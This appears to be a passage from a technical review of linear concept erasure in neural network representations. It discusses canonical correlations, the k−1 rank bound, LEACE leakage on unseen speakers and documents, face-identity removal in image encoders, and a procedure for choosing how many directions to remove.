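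The computed rank of Σ_XZ is nearly always k − 1, or d if that is smaller, because estimation error keeps the estimated class means from lining up exactly, even if the true means do. More data reduces this error but does not lower the computed rank.

The sizes of the singular values are more informative than their number. But the singular values of Σ_XZ depend on units, since multiplying a coordinate by 1,000 multiplies its covariances by 1,000 without making it a better predictor. Whitening both the representation and the labels removes this dependence:

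M = (Σ_XX^{1/2})⁺ Σ_XZ (Σ_ZZ^{1/2})⁺.

M has the same rank as Σ_XZ. Its singular values ρ_1 ≥ ρ_2 ≥ … are the canonical correlations, which lie between 0 and 1. ρ_1 is the highest correlation between a linear score of the representation and any assignment of numbers to the classes. ρ_2 is the highest such correlation when the score and the assignment are both uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on.

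To see how large these correlations would be by chance, a researcher can shuffle the labels among the inputs, recompute the correlations, and repeat this a few hundred times. Averaged over shuffles of n inputs, the labels explain a share (k − 1)/(n − 1) of any coordinate's variance. Whitened data have d uncorrelated coordinates, so the average of the summed squares is

ρ_1² + … + ρ_{k−1}² = d(k − 1)/(n − 1).

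With few classes and n much larger than d, each shuffled correlation is therefore about √(d/n). With BERT's 768 dimensions, this is 0.28 for 10,000 texts, which could easily be mistaken for a real effect, and 0.04 for all 397,340 biographies in *Bias in Bios*.

### Correlations of 0.8 and 0.05

Suppose there are three equally common classes, low, medium and high. In whitened coordinates, their means are −0.98, 0 and 0.98 on the first axis and 0.035, −0.071 and 0.035 on the second. The means are equal on every other axis. The canonical correlations are 0.8 and 0.05. If each class is normally distributed, the best linear classifier is right about 72% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

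Removing the first axis leaves only the slight difference between medium and the other two classes. The best linear classifier is now right 34.7% of the time, and a regression explains 0.25% of the variance in whether an input is medium. Strictly, the concept is not guarded until the second axis is removed too.

How much removing the second axis harms another task depends on how strongly the task's label correlates with that axis. In whitened data, the share of a task label's variance that a regression can explain is the sum of the label's squared correlations with the axes. If the label has a correlation of 0.3 with the second axis, removing that axis reduces the explainable share of the label's variance by nine percentage points, while hiding a quarter of a percentage point of the concept's variance. If the correlation is zero, the label's explainable share doesn't change.

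This assumes the researcher knows the axes. If they were estimated from 10,000 texts in 768 dimensions, the estimated second correlation would be about 0.28, almost the same as with shuffled labels. The estimated direction would be almost pure noise, because it combines a true part of length 0.05 with a random error of length 0.28. Deleting that direction would lower the true correlation only from 0.05 to 0.049.

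With 100,000 texts, the estimate would be about 0.10 and the shuffled value 0.088. A test could detect that difference, but deleting the estimated direction would still leave a correlation of 0.043. A significant singular value is evidence that a direction exists, but the estimated direction may be too inaccurate for erasure.

The error in the first direction matters more. If ε = √(d/n) is the length of the random error, deleting the estimated direction leaves a correlation of

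ρε / √(ρ² + ε²).

For ρ = 0.8 and 10,000 texts, this is 0.26, about five times the second correlation. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 300,000 texts. A researcher with 10,000 texts would gain far more from collecting more data than from removing a second direction. Regularising the estimate of Σ_XX would not help, because what a full-rank eraser deletes depends only on the column space of the estimated Σ_XZ.

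### Leakage on unseen data

Researchers cannot see this error if they test an eraser on the data they used to fit it, because LEACE leaves nothing in that data for a linear predictor to use. Naowarat and colleagues therefore split their data into three parts, using one to find the subspace, another to train classifiers, and the third to test them.

For the speech model HuBERT, they found the subspaces from five hours of recordings by 40 speakers, then trained and tested the classifiers on recordings by 40 other speakers. The table gives the classifiers' percentage accuracy on 39 speech sounds (phones) and on speaker identity, using only the part of each vector inside or outside the subspace.

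| Method | Phones, inside | Phones, outside | Speakers, inside | Speakers, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 87.0 | 85.6 | 47.3 | 63.0 |
| Discriminant analysis | 82.5 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 63.6 |
| Cross-covariance | 76.6 | 29.6 | 18.0 | 54.4 |
| LEACE | 82.6 | 29.6 | 48.9 | 54.4 |
| Random | 57.9 | 87.6 | 7.5 | 77.4 |
| Full vectors | 87.8 | – | 79.9 | – |
| Majority guess | 7.8 | – | 2.7 | – |

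LEACE and the cross-covariance method delete the same subspace, so they leave the same amount outside it. For phones, that is 29.6%, nearly four times the majority rate. If the vectors were independent, sampling noise would probably be much too small to explain this, since HuBERT computes one every 20 milliseconds, or about 900,000 in five hours. But neighbouring vectors are similar, and all of them come from 40 people. A new speaker's average vector for a given sound presumably differs somewhat from theirs.

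The gap is much larger for speaker identity because the test speakers were not among the classes used to find the subspace. When Naowarat and colleagues used the same speakers to find the subspace and to test, accuracy outside the LEACE subspace fell to chance. The rank was therefore high enough, but the eraser had removed the directions that distinguish a different group of speakers.

Leakage can occur even without new classes. In versions of BERT fine-tuned to predict professions, a classifier could still identify gender with 68.5% accuracy after LEACE, compared with 58.6% in the original BERT. Always guessing the majority gender would give 53.5%.

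Kiepura and colleagues found leakage in document vectors too. They fitted LEACE to the true languages or sources of documents in six collections, then trained new classifiers on held-out documents. Erasure lowered the classifiers' scores from about 1.0 to between 0.577 and 0.658, where 0.5 is chance. The two smallest collections had the highest scores, as one would expect from sampling noise. But sample size does not explain all the variation, because two collections of 8,352 Swiss legal texts scored 0.577 and 0.644. Perhaps they differed because the researchers kept whole laws together when they split the second.

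*Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* (2026) warns against reading such leftovers as further dimensions of the concept, because finite samples can also produce them. If a new probe fails on the fitting data but succeeds on held-out data, the first remedy to try is more or broader data.

### Concepts with hundreds of classes

The k − 1 bound is most useful when k is small. Speaker identity has as many classes as there are people, and any dataset contains only a few of them. Naowarat and colleagues refitted LEACE on 1,172 speakers, which gives a bound of 1,171 directions, more than the 768 dimensions of the space. They kept only the leading directions and tested on the same 40 unseen speakers as before.

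| Directions removed | Speaker accuracy (%) | Phone accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 39.7 | 87.6 |
| 100 | 23.8 | 87.4 |
| 200 | 15.4 | 86.8 |
| 500 | 6.9 | 82.9 |
| 700 | 3.7 | 63.4 |
| 768 (all) | 2.7 | 7.9 |

Using more speakers lowered the leakage from 54.4% to 39.7% at the same number of directions. Lowering it further required removing hundreds of directions. Phone accuracy barely changed over the first 200, so anyone who wants to hide the speaker but keep the words could reasonably remove many more than 40. The choice depends on how much leakage is acceptable and how much phone accuracy matters, because no point in the table marks the "true" rank of speaker identity.

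A similar choice arises for companies that search images for duplicates or fraud and do not want the image vectors to identify faces. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) averaged 20 photographs of each of 320 people and removed the leading directions along which these averages differ. The bound for 320 people is 319 directions, but they tested several ranks on 80 other people and looked for the smallest that met a privacy target. They chose 256 directions for the image encoder DINOv2 and 192 for three others.

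The target was for a linear verifier to recognise at most 5% of pairs of photographs of the same person, with its threshold set to accept about one in 10,000 pairs of different people. The table gives this percentage for a further 80 people from CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, when the verifier had 16 training images per person.

| Encoder | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
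| DINOv3 | 6.8 | 2.8 |
| CLIP | 19.8 | 13.0 |
| SSCD | 9.8 | 4.4 |

CLIP misses the target by a wide margin, although its figure fell from 14.1% to 2.3% on a second dataset. These percentages are uncertain because the CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to check an error rate of one in 10,000. A separate comparison of ranks gives 3.5% for CLIP at the same rank on the same dataset, down from 7.3%.

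Accuracy at classifying ordinary images stayed within about 7% of its original level for every encoder except SSCD, which lost about 15% and was not designed for that task.

George and colleagues conclude that identity occupies a compact subspace shared across datasets. The subspace is not very compact for DINOv3, where the projection removes half of the 384 dimensions. As evidence of sharing, they report that the best-aligned directions of subspaces from two datasets have a cosine similarity above 0.99, but two random subspaces of these sizes would be expected to reach between 0.94 and 1 because they fill so much of the space. A projection fitted on one dataset usually protected the other about as well, which is better evidence of sharing.

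#### When exact erasure deletes everything

The rank can also reach d without a large number of classes. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* examines what a medical model learns beyond the features experts already use, by removing the experts' features from the model's vectors. In its four-dimensional example, the correlations between the expert features and the model's features are 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.3, and exact erasure deletes the whole representation. This includes the last two coordinates, which are almost entirely new information, since the expert features explain only 9% of their variance.

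The method proposed there removes only directions whose canonical correlation reaches a threshold. With any threshold between 0.3 and 0.7, it removes the first two coordinates and keeps the last two. The result is not linearly guarded, which is acceptable in an audit but might not be when the aim is privacy.

The example also shows why whitening matters. The last two coordinates have small variances, so the singular values of the raw cross-covariance matrix are 2, 0.7, 0.006 and 0.003. Someone looking at these values would dismiss the last two as noise.

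In practice, the number of directions removed is sensitive to the threshold. On X-ray images of heart arteries, a threshold of 0.1 removed four directions and a threshold of 0.3 removed none. The proof that the method is stable under sampling error assumes a gap between the threshold and the nearest correlations. Regularisation lowers the correlations and is stronger in small samples, so the same threshold can remove different numbers of directions at different sample sizes.

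### Four rules for choosing the rank

Published methods choose the rank by several rules, which can give different results because they are meant to answer different questions. The table shows what four of these rules give for the example with correlations of 0.8 and 0.05, estimated from 10,000 texts in 768 dimensions.

| Rule | Directions | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| k − 1 from the labels | 2 | How many directions are always enough for these classes? |
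| Correlations above the shuffled baseline | 1 | How many directions does the sample give evidence for? |
| 98% of the squared correlations | 2 (1 with the true values) | How many directions account for most of the association? |
| Stop when a new probe fails | 1 or more | When does this probe, with this much data, stop succeeding? |

The k − 1 rule needs no data beyond the labels. If k is small, removing a direction that is only noise usually does little harm, so there is rarely a good reason to remove fewer than k − 1. The shuffled baseline becomes useful when k − 1 is a large fraction of d, or when a weak direction overlaps with something worth keeping.

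The share-of-variance rule comes from *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studies how language models learn a task from examples in a prompt. They gave Llama-3-8B prompts with 12 examples of a relation, such as countries and their capitals. They then computed the cross-covariance between the model's vectors at layer 30 and the targets across 34 relations, and kept the fewest directions that held 98% of the sum of squared singular values, which came to 68 to 73 of 4,096 dimensions. If the targets only labeled the 34 relations, the rank would be at most 33, so they must also distinguish something else, presumably the answers.

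The discarded 2% can still matter for erasure. In the medical example, the 98% rule applied to the raw singular values keeps two directions and misses both coordinates with correlations of 0.3. Noise can also make the rule keep too many directions. In the three-class example, the first direction accounts for 99.6% of the true squared correlations but only about 89% of the estimated ones, so the rule adds a second direction that is almost entirely noise.

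Stopping when a probe fails is the closest of the four to a real attack, but the result depends on the probe's training data and the size of its test set. Accuracy measured on 1,000 test inputs has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, too large to distinguish 34.7% from 33.3%. A probe with plenty of new data could keep finding what estimation errors left behind, which would push the count above k − 1. With perpendicular removal, the count also depends on the coordinates. *Iterative Erasure Counts Depend on the Choice of Coordinates* asks researchers who report such a count to specify the metric, the probe's loss and regularisation, the covariance estimator, the sample and the stopping rule.

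### Capturing and steering a concept

The bound guarantees that an eraser can hide a concept by removing k − 1 directions, but not that those directions contain all the information a model encodes about the concept, or that changing them will change the model's behaviour. In HuBERT, for example, the subspace that best predicted phones differed from the one whose removal best hid them.

Tang and colleagues tested whether their subspace could restore and redirect behaviour. They corrupted the prompts, for instance by shuffling the answers in the examples, which lowered accuracy from 66.0% to 40.0%. Copying the whole layer-30 vector from the intact prompt into the corrupted run raised accuracy to 65.5%. Copying only the part of the vector inside a 73-dimensional subspace raised it to 60.5%, and copying only the part outside it left accuracy at 40.0%.

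They also took vectors from prompts about one relation and inserted them into prompts about another. Replacing only the part in the learned subspace made the model follow the inserted relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace of the same dimension and 2.5% with no replacement.

This is good evidence that the subspace can steer the model, but it doesn't show that deleting the subspace would erase the relation. When the researchers copied the part outside the subspace, the corrupted part inside was still present and may have overridden the copied part. To test for erasure, they would have needed to train a new probe on what remains after the subspace is deleted. They also cite earlier work showing that a subspace can steer a model without being the one the model normally uses.

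### A procedure

*What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) follows many of the steps that a careful erasure experiment needs. It tests whether models trained on raw electrical recordings from the scalp rely on 63 features that clinicians measure, such as the power in a frequency band. It covers three models and five tasks, which gives 945 combinations of feature, model and task. The researchers fitted probes and erasers on training data, used validation data to choose the layer where a feature was most readable, and measured the damage from erasure on test data from other people.

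In 648 combinations, erasing the feature significantly lowered the model's performance, and by more than removing a random subspace did. In another 199, a probe could read the feature but the model apparently did not rely on it. The researchers also erased shuffled and random targets and trained new probes on the edited vectors, but a feature did not have to pass these checks to count as used, so it could count even if the eraser had not fully removed it. The random subspace sometimes had a different rank from the eraser.

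A stricter version of the procedure has six steps.

1. Fix the labels and the class of predictors. Decide whether the eraser must guard against convex losses, accuracy, predictors within subgroups or neural networks, and whether it will meet classes that are missing from the data.
2. Split the data three ways, keeping inputs from the same person or document together. On the first part, compute the canonical correlations and compare them with those from shuffled labels.
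3. Erase the full column space of Σ_XZ if k − 1 is small compared with d. Otherwise choose a rank on validation data, and state how much leakage it allows.
4. Train new probes on the second part of the data and test them on the third. Run the same probes on the fitting data, so that estimation error is not mistaken for a rank that is too low.
5. Repeat the tests after removing random subspaces of the same rank. Equal rank does not guarantee an equally large edit, so add a control that moves the vectors equally far. To match the movement of one 32-direction eraser, Kiepura and colleagues had to use 40 to 43 random directions.
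6. Add directions only for a named failure. If gender is still readable among nurses, add the difference between the class means within that group. If a neural network exploits differences in spread, add directions along which the class covariances differ, as Avitan and colleagues do with two extra directions after LEACE. If the eraser fails on new speakers, fit it on more speakers before raising the rank.

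Removing extra directions without such a reason can make the result worse. On one collection of Swiss legal texts, LEACE with the true language labels removed two directions. A linear classifier then scored 0.577 at identifying the language, and the matching document ranked in the top ten 96.9% of the time. The 32-direction eraser, fitted without those labels, did worse on both measures, at 0.616 and 91.4%. However, it hid the language better from a neural network, which scored 0.838 instead of 0.923, so the extra directions might be worth removing if neural networks are the threat named in step 1.
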